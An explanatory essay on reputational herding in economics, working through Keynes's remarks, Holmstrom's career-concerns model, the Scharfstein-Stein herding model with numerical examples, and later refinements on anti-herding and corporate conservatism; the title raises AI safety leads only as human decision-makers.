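# Reputational herding: why managers copy their peers to share the blame, and whether AI safety leads do the same

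## Keynes on failing conventionally, and what a career concern is

Reputational herding means copying an earlier decision-maker, against one's own information, to protect one's reputation for ability. Economists developed the idea for corporate investment and fund management, where people invest other people's money in uncertain projects. It fits any job in which the decisions are hard and the evaluator (such as an employer, the labour market, a board, a regulator or a court) can see how the decisions turned out but not how well the decision-maker reasoned. Loan officers and stock analysts have jobs like this, as do the people who decide which safety practices an AI developer adopts.

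A competent person may copy his peers, even when his own evidence points the other way, to protect his reputation. If he goes his own way and fails, the failure looks like his fault, but if his peers fail with him, it looks more like bad luck that hit them all. Economists call this sharing the blame.

### Two remarks by Keynes

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the point twice in the 1930s, both times about finance. He made it first in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values*, an essay he drafted for the American magazine *Vanity Fair* in August 1931, a month after the German banking crisis, and revised that October, after Britain left the gold standard.

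The essay is mostly about collateral. A bank lends less than its collateral is worth, and the difference, called the margin, protects the bank if the price falls. By Keynes's account, bankers thought a margin of 20 to 30 per cent adequate for marketable assets and 50 per cent highly conservative. Then the main raw materials and foodstuffs lost about 25 per cent on average in eighteen months. Many single commodities lost 40 to 50 per cent or more, as did the shares of leading companies in most countries. A bank that had lent 75 against shares worth 100 now held security worth 50 or 60. Keynes wrote that a "sound" banker is not someone who foresees danger and avoids it, but someone who is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him.

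Keynes, however, described the bankers as blind by nature rather than calculating, and thought that a lifetime of keeping up appearances had stopped them from questioning their own position. He did not hold them responsible for the fall in prices, which very few people had foreseen. He was harsher about the top-heavy position that collapsed in Germany, but long experience supported the ordinary lending margin. Many of the bankers of 1931 may therefore have failed together simply because they had all trusted that reasonable rule. If so, his remark about blame describes how people treated the bankers afterwards more than it explains why they had lent as they did.

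Five years later, in chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes argued that most professional investors use their skill to guess what the market will pay a few months ahead. He compared them to entrants in a newspaper competition who must pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, where the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A speculator of this kind follows the crowd to make money, regardless of how it affects his reputation.

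Keynes argued that where committees, boards or banks manage the money, the most criticism falls on the long-term investor, who buys on his own estimate of what an asset will yield over its life. Such an investor is bound to look eccentric and rash to average opinion. People take his success as proof of his rashness, and if he fails in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely, they show him little mercy. So according to worldly wisdom, Keynes wrote, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

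This goes much further than the 1931 remark, which assumes only that a banker suffers less from a shared failure than from failing alone. The 1936 committee prefers a conventional man who lost money to an unconventional one who made it. To do so, it must already see unusual choices as a sign of bad judgement and attribute good results to luck. Such committees may well exist, but the weaker 1931 claim is easier to build a theory on because it assumes only that people draw inferences from results, without any prejudice against unusual choices.

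### What an evaluator learns from one result

Keynes did not explain how a committee uses an investor's results to form an opinion of him. Economists explained this around 1980, while studying why salaried managers run large companies well even though they own little of them.

Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, answered that employers judge them on their record. Past successes and failures give employers information about a manager's talents, so this year's result changes what they will offer him later, even if his salary this year is fixed. Fama called this process "ex post settling up", and he argued that under suitable conditions a manager loses in future pay the full cost of anything he does at the company's expense. He can even lose more than that. Fama pointed out that young economists can easily imagine cases where the quality of one article changes their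 own market value by more than it matters to the publisher.

Bengt Holmstrom put this claim into an explicit model in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which he wrote in 1982. The paper is the usual starting point for the theory of career concerns. A manager has career concerns when his decisions today are influenced by what present and future employers will infer from them about his ability. In the model, a manager's output is the sum of his ability, his effort and random noise. Nobody knows his ability for certain, including him. Employers see only the output. They work out how much effort to expect, subtract it, and treat the remainder as evidence of ability, which they average with what they believed before.

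The weight employers give a manager's newest result depends on how much they already know about him. Suppose the noise in a single result is as large as the initial uncertainty about his ability. His first result then gets a weight of one half in the employers' opinion, and his tenth a weight of one eleventh. He therefore has a lot to gain from effort early in his career, and he works hard. Employers expect this effort, so it doesn't mislead them about his ability, but if he eased off, they would read the lower output as lower ability. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected several errors in Holmstrom's derivation, including a sum that began one period too early, and found the results qualitatively the same. Holmstrom concluded, in response to Fama, that reputation produces the right amount of effort only under quite restrictive assumptions.

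The second half of his paper matters more for herding, because there the manager chooses among projects, and each choice becomes a test of his ability. The inference uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose half of all managers are able, and that an able manager's projects succeed 80 per cent of the time and a less able manager's 50 per cent. If 200 managers, 100 of each type, run one project each, 130 succeed, and 80 of those are able. One success therefore raises the probability that a manager is able from 50 per cent to 80/130, about 62 per cent. Of the 70 who fail, 20 are able, so one failure lowers it to about 29 per cent.

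A second project might succeed 70 times in 100 under able managers and 60 times in 100 under less able ones. The overall chance of success is still 65 per cent, so if the payoffs are also the same, the company has no reason to prefer either project, but the manager does. On the second project a success raises his reputation only to 54 per cent and a failure lowers it only to 43 per cent, because the outcome depends less on who was in charge. His expected reputation is the same on both projects, the 50 per cent he started with, so a manager who dislikes risk will lean towards projects that reveal little about him, and will like having no project best of all. A flat wage does not remove this preference. If he comes to look able, other employers will bid for him, so his future income depends on his reputation whatever his present contract says.

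In Holmstrom's last example, the manager has a signal, meaning private but imperfect information about whether a decision will turn out well. A project gains or loses one unit. A less able manager has an even chance of success, while an able one has a chance that only he can see, anywhere from zero to one. The company would like him to invest whenever that chance is above one half, and at first it assumes that he does. It therefore expects an able manager's chosen projects to succeed three times in four on average. If the company again starts by putting the probability that he is able at 50 per cent, a success raises it to 60 and a failure lowers it to 33. A manager whose signal puts the chance of success barely above one half can expect to end up at about 47, below the starting 50, so he turns the project down even though the company would want him to invest.

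Once the company realises that he declines the marginal projects, it expects even better results from those he accepts, so a failure counts against him more heavily and he raises his threshold again. The only stable outcome is that he never invests, even if he is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom did not think the problem was this severe in real companies. Rewards may rise steeply for those at the top, which makes a gamble on one's reputation worth taking, and a manager who knows he is better than his reputation may take risks to prove it.

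The manager has no peers to copy in any of these examples. Career concerns alone make him cautious, and he protects himself by doing nothing. Many jobs do not allow that, because a buyer must buy from someone and a fund manager must hold something. A person in such a job can still look for the option whose failure would hurt his reputation least, and that may be the one his peers have already chosen. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein formalised this reason for copying peers in 1990.

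### Three reasons for acting alike

A manager can do what his peers do without trying to protect himself. Suppose several bakery chains must each sign a long-term contract with one of two flour mills, one established and one new. All the chains choose the established mill.

They may have done so because the new mill had just raised its price by a fifth. Every buyer would then have read the same price list and drawn the same conclusion, even without knowing that the other chains existed. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, do not count it as herding, because the people do not influence one another.

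Or the prices were equal and the buyers learned from each other. Suppose each chain runs a private baking trial that identifies the better mill seven times in ten, and buyers can see one another's contracts but not one another's trials. The first buyer follows her trial and signs with the established mill. The second signs with the same mill if his trial agrees with her choice, and tosses a coin if it does not, since the evidence is then evenly balanced. Say he also signs with the established mill. The third buyer's trial favours the new mill, but she weighs it against the first two contracts and calculates that the established mill still has a 57 per cent chance of being the better one, so she picks it. The fourth buyer learns nothing from her decision, because she would have made it whatever her trial had shown. He is therefore in the same position and also picks the established mill whatever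 his trial shows, as does every buyer after him.

This is an information cascade, in which people copy because earlier choices are strong enough evidence to outweigh a private signal. The third buyer is not worried about her reputation and would choose the same way with her own money. She may still be wrong. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculated that when private signals are right only 55 per cent of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong option in about 43 per cent of cases, hardly better than the 45 per cent error rate of a person deciding alone. Because everyone's later trials are wasted, a cascade rests on little evidence, and a small piece of public news can break it.

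Reputational herding requires a buyer who still favours the new mill after this reasoning. Suppose only one chain has signed so far, with the established mill, and the second buyer has run a longer trial, one that is right eight times in ten. Her trial favours the new mill. Allowing for what the first buyer must have seen, she puts the chance that the new mill is better at 63 per cent, so her company should want that contract. But she signs with the established mill, because if the new one lets her down, her board will ask why she passed over the supplier the other chain uses, whereas if the established one does, two experienced buyers will have made the same mistake.

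The three cases differ in what would change each buyer's mind. If the other contracts were hidden, the buyers who reacted to the price list would choose as before, while the other two might switch. If nobody could ever trace the decision to the person who made it, only the last buyer would switch. People can also act alike because they like to conform, because they are penalized for deviating, or because a product becomes more useful as more people use it (Hirshleifer and Teoh give the example of email). Bikhchandani and Sharma add pay contracts that measure a fund manager against his rivals. These have much the same effect as reputational herding, but the reward for staying near the others is written into the contract and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the manager's talent.

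An outsider who sees a row of identical contracts can run neither of those tests. He can allow for the price list and other public facts, as far as he can identify them. But Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that any remaining similarity could come from cascades, reputation or pay, and that it is hard to tell which without data on what the decision-makers believed. Asking the buyers may not help much either, because a buyer in a cascade would truthfully say "Everybody uses them", and that is also the obvious answer for a buyer who wanted protection from blame.

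Two questions remain about any group of professionals who act alike. When do they have an incentive to copy each other, given what the evaluator can see and what he believes about able people? And how can anyone tell that kind of copying from copying for good reasons?

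## The 1990 model: why a manager copies the one before

The main idea of *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) is that managers have a reason to copy one another when able people tend to make the same mistakes, because an evaluator would then treat a shared failure more leniently than a lone one. The model has only two managers, who make one decision each, and an example can be worked through by simple counting.

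### Two managers and one investment

Two companies consider the same kind of investment. Random Economist's *Discussion* (2011), an anonymous blogger's summary of the paper, gives the example of industrial firms weighing a new cost-saving technology that will pay off in some circumstances and lose money in others. Manager A decides first whether to invest. Manager B sees her choice but not her reasons, then makes his own choice. Afterwards everyone learns whether the investment was good.

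Each manager is either able or less able (the paper calls them "smart" and "dumb"). Nobody knows which managers are able, including the managers themselves, but everyone knows what share of them are. Before deciding, each manager privately receives a good or bad signal about the investment. An able manager's signal is more likely to be good if the investment is going to succeed than if it is going to fail. A less able manager's signal is noise, equally likely to be good either way. A manager can't tell which kind of signal he has, so he knows that it may be worthless.

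The labour market, meaning the employers who might hire these managers later, evaluates them. These employers see both managers' choices and the outcome, but never the signals, and they work out the probability that each manager is able. That probability is the manager's reputation, and in the basic model he cares about nothing else, not even the company's profit.

Employers also learn whether the investment would have paid off, even if both managers turned it down. In Holmstrom's last example, a cautious manager could protect himself by never investing. Here refusing is risky, because it amounts to a forecast that the investment will fail, which can turn out to be wrong. The assumption that employers learn the outcome suits fund management, where anyone can look up what happened to a share that a manager declined to buy, but it is less realistic for a machine that nobody bought.

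### What the managers' signals reveal about them

The model assumes that able managers have correlated signals, which tend to agree even when they are wrong. *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides on the paper (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), describes able managers as seeing "a piece of the same truth" and less able ones as seeing unrelated noise. Suppose the cost-saving technology pays off only if fuel stays expensive. Two able managers study the same market data and conclude that it will. Then somebody discovers a large gas field and the price collapses. Both managers lose money, though neither was careless. A less able manager may have rejected the technology on an unfounded hunch about fuel, and would now look wise.

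Random Economist explains in a second post that employers therefore judge a manager both by whether his decision was profitable and by whether it matched the other manager's. A match counts in his favour whether or not the decision was profitable, because able managers agree more often than less able ones.

Scharfstein and Stein also assume that able and less able managers receive good signals equally often overall, so a manager learns nothing about his own ability from his signal alone. Without this assumption, a manager could have a reason to hide his signal even if he had no peer to copy. For example, suppose 70 per cent of investments succeed, an able manager's signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and a less able manager's signal is a coin flip. Able managers then get a good signal 62 per cent of the time, and less able ones 50 per cent. A bad signal is therefore a sign of low ability,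 and a manager who received one would do better to invest as if it had been good. The assumption removes this motive, so any copying in the model comes from the presence of another manager.

### What employers would conclude from honest choices

Suppose half of all managers are able, and the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. An able manager's signal is right (good before a success or bad before a failure) 80 per cent of the time, and a less able manager's is a coin flip. Two able managers always receive the same signal, the most extreme case of correlation. An able manager gets a good signal before 80 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures, or half the time overall. A less able manager also gets a good signal half the time, so a signal alone doesn't reveal ability, as the model assumes.

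If employers judge A only on her choice and the outcome, she does best to follow her signal. It is right 65 per cent of the time, the average of 80 and 50. As in the Bayes' rule example above, a correct choice raises her reputation from 0.50 to 0.62 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.29. Her expected reputation is therefore 0.50 if she follows her signal and 0.40 if she goes against it. Because she follows it, B can infer her signal from her choice.

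Now suppose employers believe that B follows his signal too. Take 400 pairs of managers, 100 for each combination of types, and count how often each manager is right.

| | Both right | Only B right | Both wrong | Only B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both able (100 pairs) | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Only A able (100 pairs) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Only B able (100 pairs) | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither able (100 pairs) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
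| All pairs | 185 | 75 | 65 | 75 |
| Pairs in which B is able | 120 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| B's reputation | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Two able managers never disagree, so the top row has 80 pairs who are both right and 20 who are both wrong. If only A is able, she is right in 80 pairs, and B's coin flip is also right in half of those. The third row is the same with the roles reversed. If neither is able, all four results are equally likely. B's reputation after a given result is the share of pairs with that result in which he is able. When both are right, for example, it is 120 out of 185, or 0.65.

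In the table, a mistake lowers B's reputation from 0.50 to 0.46 if A makes it too, and to 0.13 if B makes it alone. This difference is the model's version of sharing the blame. It comes mostly from the 20 pairs in which two able managers received the same misleading signal. Without those pairs, B would be able in only 10 of the 45 remaining shared failures, and a shared failure would lower his reputation to 0.22.

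The table also shows that B gains more from being right with A than from being right alone, even though people often admire someone who was right when others were wrong. Able managers never disagree with each other in this example, so if only B was right, either he is able and A is not, or he is less able and was lucky. The second possibility is likely enough to hold his reputation down.

### Why B copies A

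Suppose A has refused to invest, and B's signal is good. In the 150 pairs whose signals conflict, each manager is right 75 times, so B now thinks the investment has an even chance of paying off. He is able in only 50 of those pairs, so once the signals conflict, the probability that he is able falls to one third, even before anyone knows the outcome.

If he invests, employers will see that he disagreed with A. His reputation will be 0.53 if the investment succeeds and 0.13 if it fails, an average of 0.33. If he refuses, employers will think that his signal was bad, like A's. His reputation will then be 0.46 if the investment would have succeeded and 0.65 if it would have failed, an average of 0.56. Compared with refusing, investing raises his reputation by 0.07 if the investment succeeds and lowers it by 0.52 if it fails.

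B therefore copies A's refusal. By the same reasoning, he would copy her investment if his own signal were bad. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by acting differently, and everybody's beliefs about the others are correct. In a separating equilibrium, a manager's choices also reveal his signal. No such equilibrium exists here, because if employers believed that B's choice revealed his signal, he would copy A whenever his signal conflicted with hers, and their belief would be wrong.

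Employers would expect this and trust his agreement less, but he still wouldn't follow his own signal. If they believed that half of the managers with conflicting signals copy A, the average reputation from copying would fall from 0.56 to about 0.52. That is still far above the 0.33 from not copying, so the other half would want to copy too.

When they all copy, the result is a pooling equilibrium, in which B copies A whatever his signal is. Employers then learn nothing about B from his choice, so his reputation stays at 0.50 whether he and A turn out to be right or wrong.

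This is an equilibrium only if dissent is worse than copying, which depends on what employers would think of a dissenter. Nobody dissents in this equilibrium, so the model needs an assumption about what employers would believe if someone did. The obvious assumption is that a dissenter had a signal that conflicted with A's and followed it. Dissent would then lead to the 0.53 or 0.13 in the table. A manager with a conflicting signal would expect 0.33, and one whose signal agreed with A's would expect 0.24, because he would probably turn out to be wrong. Both are below the 0.50 from copying, so nobody dissents.

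Other employer beliefs would also support the equilibrium, as long as they leave the dissenter expecting 0.50 or less. If employers took every dissenter for an able manager, every B would want to dissent and the equilibrium would break down. But nothing in the model justifies that belief, because B doesn't know whether he is able.

The model has other equilibria, some of them strange. Since a manager does not care about profit, his decision to invest serves only as a message to employers, who could interpret it in any way. Moreno de Barreda notes that B could just as well always do the opposite of A. In a comment on the 1990 paper, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) point out that Scharfstein and Stein avoid this problem by choosing the interpretation that is best for the companies.

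B's incentive to copy depends heavily on how many managers are able. For a version of the model in which able managers all receive the same signal, Ottaviani and Sørensen give a formula for the average reputation of a manager who reveals that he disagreed with his predecessor. If half of all managers are able, the formula gives the same 0.33. If 90 per cent are able, his reputation falls from 0.90 to 0.47, but if 10 per cent are able, it falls only from 0.10 to about 0.09. The incentive to conform is therefore strongest in professions whose members are mostly competent, at least if competent people nearly always see the same evidence.

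A gets no protection from B making the same choice. Employers know that B would have copied whatever A did, so they judge A as if she had acted alone, and her reputation still goes to 0.62 or 0.29. A risk-averse manager would rather go second, but the model fixes the order.

Keynes's stronger remark of 1936, that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally, also holds in the model when able managers are right less than 75 per cent of the time. If they were right only 60 per cent of the time, a lone success would leave B at 0.40, below the 0.50 he keeps by failing alongside A. The remark is narrowly false in the example, where a lone success leaves him at 0.53. Below 75 per cent, employers who believe that able managers rarely disagree with each other will rate the conventional failure higher, even if they have no prejudice against unusual choices.

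### What the copying costs

Suppose the investment gains 12 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails. If A's signal is good, the chance of success is 65 per cent and investing gains 4.3 on average. If her signal is bad, the chance is 35 per cent and investing loses 2.3 on average. A's company therefore wants her to follow her signal, and she does.

If A has refused and B's signal is good, B refuses too, which leaves B's company worse off. The chance of success is 50 per cent, so investing is worth half of 12 minus half of 10, or +1. An owner in B's position would invest, even after allowing for what A must have seen, so this isn't an information cascade.

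This case comes up about 19 per cent of the time, so the average loss is small, roughly 0.2 per opportunity. But the loss can be larger if more money is at stake. If success brought 18 instead of 12, A would still be right to refuse on a bad signal, but a B with a good signal who copied her would be turning down an investment worth +4. He would refuse just as readily as before, because the profit isn't his.

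Copying can also lead to too much investment. If success gains 10 and failure loses 12, investing is worth −1 on average when the two managers' signals conflict. If A has invested and B's signal is bad, B's company would want him to refuse, but he copies A and invests.

Adding more managers would not correct the mistake. A third manager who saw A and B refuse would know that B had copied, so she would learn only A's signal from their decisions, as B had. She would copy for the same reason, and so would everyone after her. Ten managers who decided this way would be right 65 per cent of the time, the same as A alone.

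Managers as a group gain nothing by copying. Employers take the copying into account, so B's average reputation is 0.50 whether he copies or follows his own signal. If he could commit in advance to following his signal, he would lose nothing on average, and his company would be better off. But he would want to break that commitment as soon as he saw that A's choice contradicted his signal.

If B had to decide before he learned A's choice, he would follow his own signal. Following it would give him 0.50 on average, and going against it would give him 0.36, because he would then usually disagree with A and probably be wrong as well.

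### Companies, markets and meetings

Scharfstein and Stein apply the model to corporate investment, the stock market and decisions inside firms. The model fits corporate investment best. According to Random Economist, it assumes that an investment's price doesn't rise no matter how many managers want it. That is reasonable when separate companies buy the same equipment at a list price, because one firm's purchase doesn't necessarily raise the price for the next.

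The stock market example concerns the months before the crash of 19 October 1987. In Random Economist's account of the paper, most professional investors thought American share prices were too high, but few were eager to sell. An investor who sold too early would be one of the few to miss further gains. If he held on and the market fell, everyone else would have suffered the same loss, so his own would not look so bad.

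The psychology of the 1987 investors is the same as B's, but the model doesn't fit their case perfectly. In the model, a manager doesn't know what later managers privately think. The investors of 1987 seem to have known that many of their peers shared their doubts, so they had more evidence against holding shares than B has against A's choice. Share prices also rise when many people buy, so the crowd changes each investor's gains and losses. The paper discusses changing prices later on, as Random Economist mentions.

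Inside a firm, the evaluator might be a boss who asks colleagues for their opinions in turn. Suppose A advises against the investment from the example, and then B does too. If both were speaking honestly, the chance of success would be 26 per cent. But if B would have echoed A whatever he thought, the two objections contain only one signal, and the chance is 35 per cent. The boss loses B's information either way, and a boss who doesn't realise that B would have echoed A also becomes too confident that the investment would fail. The boss could avoid both problems by asking for written opinions before the meeting, because B is honest when he can't see A's choice.

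### The role of correlation, and what the basic model leaves out

Scharfstein and Stein claimed that herding requires "smart managers' prediction errors to be at least partially correlated". This is true in the worked example. If able managers' signals were independent of each other, A's result would not be evidence about B's ability, so B's reputation would be 0.62 if he was right and 0.29 if he was wrong. When their signals conflicted, B would have an even chance of being right whichever way he chose. He would expect a reputation of 0.45 whether he copied or dissented, so he would have no reason to hide his signal. Even a slight correlation would make copying the better choice. However, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the claim depends on special assumptions and fails in most versions of the model.

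In the basic model, B's pay doesn't depend on profit. If it did, he would have a reason to follow his signal. Suppose a manager known to be able would earn 3 more over his career than one known to be less able, in the same units as the investment's gains and losses. If employers expected B to be honest, copying would be worth about 0.67 more to him than dissent. When investing is worth +1, he would need two thirds of the profit to make up for that, and few managers get such a large share. When investing is worth +4, a sixth would be enough. Profit-sharing is therefore most likely to stop copying when copying would lose the most money.

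The model also assumes that managers know nothing about their own ability, although an experienced manager usually has some idea. In the example, a B who knew he was able could work out from a conflicting signal that A was less able, because two able managers always agree. He would know that his own signal was right 80 per cent of the time, so he would have more to gain from dissent than a less able manager. Employers who realised this would think better of dissenters, which would weaken the belief that keeps everybody copying.

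## Corrections of 1994 to 2000: when managers copy and when they stand apart

B copies A in the 1990 model because able managers tend to make the same mistakes. In a June 2000 comment in the *American Economic Review*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that B will usually copy A even if able managers' mistakes are unrelated. Scharfstein and Stein replied in the same issue.

### The exact prior behind the 1990 result

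Ottaviani and Sørensen traced the claim about correlated signals to the assumption that able and less able managers receive good signals equally often. In the running example (half of all managers able, able managers right 80 per cent of the time, less able ones right half the time), this is true only if the prior, the probability of success that everyone shares before any signal arrives, is exactly 0.50. If signals are independent, B is indifferent between copying and dissenting only at that prior, so correlation is needed to break the tie only in that case.

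Suppose the signals are independent and the prior chance of success is 0.55. A gets a good signal and invests, and B gets a bad one. The signals are equally reliable, so they cancel out and B's estimate returns to 0.55. If employers expect B to follow his signal, his reputation will again go to 0.62 if he is right and 0.29 if he is wrong, whatever A did.

If B copies A and invests, he has a 55 per cent chance of ending with a reputation of 0.62 and a 45 per cent chance of ending with 0.29, which averages 0.467. If he refuses, the chances are reversed and the average is 0.434. So he invests whatever his signal was, and his reputation stays at 0.50, as in the 1990 model.

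Suppose the investment gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 13 if it fails. A's company wants her to follow her signal, because investing is worth about +3.0 after a good signal and −3.9 after a bad one. B's company would want him to refuse when his signal conflicts with hers, because 55 per cent of 10 minus 45 per cent of 13 is −0.35. An owner in B's place would refuse, so this is not an information cascade.

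With independent signals of this simple kind, B backs whichever outcome he thinks more likely, as if gains and losses were the same size. Investing is worthwhile for his company only if the chance of success is above 56.5 per cent, but he invests whenever it is above 50. He therefore goes wrong only when the chance lies between those figures. This error is much narrower than with correlated signals, where B would turn down an investment worth +4.

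A manager's indifference to profit can even help later investors. With the prior back at 0.50, a gain of 12 and a loss of 10, an owner who gets a bad signal after A has invested still expects to make +1. She therefore invests whatever her signal, and nobody can learn it from her choice. A manager in the same position has nothing to gain from hiding his bad signal, so he may refuse to invest, and later investors can then use his evidence.

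This openness ends if A and B both invest. A third manager with a bad signal then thinks success is 65 per cent likely. She expects 0.50 from copying and 0.40 from dissenting, so she copies, and so does everyone after her. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that copying always starts in a long enough line of managers with independent signals, whatever the prior.

### Belief about the outcome, and belief about the manager

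A's choice can influence B in two ways. First, it is evidence about the investment, so it changes B's estimate of the chance of success. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this the probability channel, and it also produces information cascades. Second, if signals are correlated, A's choice changes what employers will think of B after a given outcome, because agreement suggests that both managers are able. This is the payoff channel, and it is the only one of the two that involves sharing the blame.

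When the prior is 0.55, B copies A only because her choice has made success look more likely and his reputation depends on being right rather than on his company's profit. Failing with her is no better for him than failing alone, since either failure leaves his reputation at 0.29 if employers think he followed his signal.

The two channels lead to different behaviour if A refuses to invest. If the prior is still 0.55 and B gets a good signal, he again thinks success is 55 per cent likely. With independent signals, he expects 0.467 from investing and 0.434 from refusing, so he contradicts A and invests. With the perfectly correlated signals of the previous section, he expects about 0.35 from investing and 0.55 from refusing, so he copies her refusal. A manager who hopes to share the blame copies a predecessor whichever choice the predecessor made, while a manager influenced only by the probability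 channel copies the expected choice but may contradict the surprising one.

Independent signals can cause trouble even when gains and losses are equal. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed this by adding a third kind of signal, a blank, which is equally common among able and less able managers and gives no evidence either way. Say a fifth of all signals are blank, the prior is exactly 0.50, and A tosses a coin to decide when her signal is blank. She invests, and B then gets a bad signal, so he puts the investment's chance of success at 47 per cent.

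Suppose employers expect B to refuse only if his signal was bad. Refusing then reveals that he had a definite opinion, so his reputation will be 0.29 if the investment would have succeeded and 0.62 if it would have failed. If he invests, employers can't tell whether he had a good signal or a blank, so his reputation rises only to 0.58 after a success and falls only to 0.375 after a failure. With a bad signal, his reputation will average 0.472 if he invests and 0.461 if he refuses, so he invests even though he thinks the investment will probably fail. If employers instead expect a manager with a blank to refuse as well, managers with blanks will prefer to invest. Neither expectation can hold, so B copies A whatever he has seen. If gains and losses are both 10, a company whose B has a bad signal loses 0.65 on average when he copies.

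Correlation does matter when A and B are considering unrelated projects. Her choice then contains no evidence about his project, and he could have a reason to copy her only if their signals were correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen found it hard to justify assuming such a correlation.

Suppose managers sometimes find proof of how an investment will turn out, and an able manager has a 20 per cent chance of finding it and a less able one a 10 per cent chance. A has invested, and B finds proof that the investment will fail. If signals are independent, B refuses to invest. Any later manager who found the same proof would also refuse, so a mistaken consensus cannot last for ever.

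If able managers always see the same evidence, however, B's refusal shows that he and A can't both be able, since an able A would have found the proof too. The project will certainly fail, as B expects, but employers who thought highly of A will still doubt B. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition, if employers had put the chance that A is able above about 53 per cent, B keeps quiet and invests in a project he knows will fail. The threshold falls further if the able find proof only slightly more often than the less able, because finding it is then weak evidence of ability.

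### Managers who know something about their own ability

In all these cases, managers know no more about their own ability than their employers do. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* treats this as plausible in organisations that monitor their staff closely and evaluate them often, but less plausible for the self-employed, who probably know more about their ability than the market does.

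Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, studied stock analysts who forecast company earnings and whose pay depends on how able their clients think they are. He showed that analysts tend to keep their forecasts closer to existing expectations and to other analysts' published forecasts than their information justifies, and that weaker analysts do this to appear more able.

Suppose the running example has only one manager and a prior probability of success of 0.70. If she knows nothing about her ability, she invests even after a bad signal, because success is still about 56 per cent likely, and employers learn nothing from her choice. Now suppose managers know their own ability. The able ones follow their signals, which are good enough to be worth revealing. The less able know that their signals are noise and would like to invest every time. But if they all did, employers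 would take any refusal as proof of ability, and the less able would start refusing too. In equilibrium, the less able invest about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they followed their signals. The choices are therefore biased towards what everyone expected, as in Trueman's analysis, but they still give employers some information.

Most managers know something about their own talent, but not everything. Using a model in *Herding over the career*, Avery and Chevalier (1999) found that managers copy others if they have no private information about their ability, and depart from others too much if they have enough of it.

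Ottaviani and Sørensen worked out when managers switch from copying to dissenting. In their model, each manager receives a private hint about his own ability, either promising or unpromising, that employers do not see. Suppose again that the prior is 0.50 and signals are perfectly correlated, and that B has a promising hint and a signal that conflicts with A's. If B could convince employers of both the hint and the signal, his expected reputation from dissenting would depend on how promising the hint was. It would be 0.43 if the hint put his chance of being able at 0.60, which is less than the 0.50 he keeps by copying, but 0.67 if the hint put that chance at 0.80.

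A manager with a promising hint breaks even when his confidence in himself is 0.67. Below that, everyone copies A, including the managers with promising hints, and above it, not everyone does. If signals are independent, the threshold is only 0.55, because conflict with A then casts less doubt on B's ability. So Scharfstein and Stein's claim that copying requires correlated signals holds for managers between 0.55 and 0.67, who have some private confidence in themselves but not much.

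The change restores honest decisions only in part, because once promising managers dissent, dissent becomes a sign of promise and unpromising managers have a reason to imitate it. Suppose half the managers are promising, with a hint that puts their chance of being able at 80 per cent, and the other half are unpromising, with a hint that puts it at 20 per cent. When A's and B's signals conflict, a promising B thinks A has only a 35 per cent chance of being right. If gains and losses are equal, his company wants him to dissent, and he does.

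When an unpromising B receives a signal that conflicts with A's, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she is right, so his company would like him to copy her. But if no unpromising manager dissented, employers would assume that every dissenter was promising. B's average payoff would then be 0.56 from dissenting and only 0.46 from copying. Some unpromising managers therefore dissent, which lowers employers' opinion of dissenters until the two choices are equally attractive, when about 15 per cent of the unpromising managers with conflicting signals contradict A.

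This is anti-herding, in which people depart from others more than their information justifies in order to appear capable. It looks like independent thinking, and most of the dissenters in the example are right to dissent, but the unpromising ones know they are wrong 60 per cent of the time. In this version of the model, no level of self-knowledge removes the problem, because below the threshold too few managers use their own evidence, and above it some contradict good evidence from others.

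*Anti-herding and strategic consultation (2003)* finds that some decision-makers deliberately decide alone even when advice is free. Advisers who care only about getting a good decision may also shade their recommendations, because they expect the decision-maker to depart too far from the advice.

A contest can have a similar effect even when forecasters have no private knowledge of their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) found in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* that forecasts end up too far apart when the most accurate forecaster takes the whole prize. If ten forecasters all predict 3 per cent growth and are right, they must share the prize, but one who predicts 4 per cent and is right wins all of it. He may therefore predict 4 per cent even if he thinks 3 per cent is more likely.

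### Safe choices without shared blame

Managers may also make the same choice because of how evaluators measure them or what evaluators already believe, even when able people's mistakes are unrelated. Three models from 1995 and 1996 describe such pressures, though in one, young managers have a reason to stand apart instead.

Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, starts from the fact that evaluators compare managers with their peers. If everyone uses the standard method, an industry-wide shock affects everyone's results, so an evaluator can subtract it. A manager who tries something new has no such benchmark, so the evaluator can't separate his ability from his luck.

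Suppose a manager's ability changes profit by anywhere from −6 to +6, and the board fires anyone whose ability it estimates to be below zero. If he uses the standard method, a shock that hits the whole industry also adds or subtracts 4, and the board can work out his ability exactly by comparing him with his peers. If he innovates, profit is 3 higher on average, but a shock of the same size hits only him. In this simplified version, the board subtracts the expected 3 and treats the rest as his ability.

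A manager with an ability of +1 is safe if he uses the standard method. If he innovates, the board sees either 5 or −3, and he has an even chance of losing his job, so he sticks to the standard method even though the innovation is better for the company. A manager at +5 can innovate safely, because even bad luck leaves him at 1. A manager at −1 is certain to lose his job with the standard method, so he innovates too, hoping for good luck.

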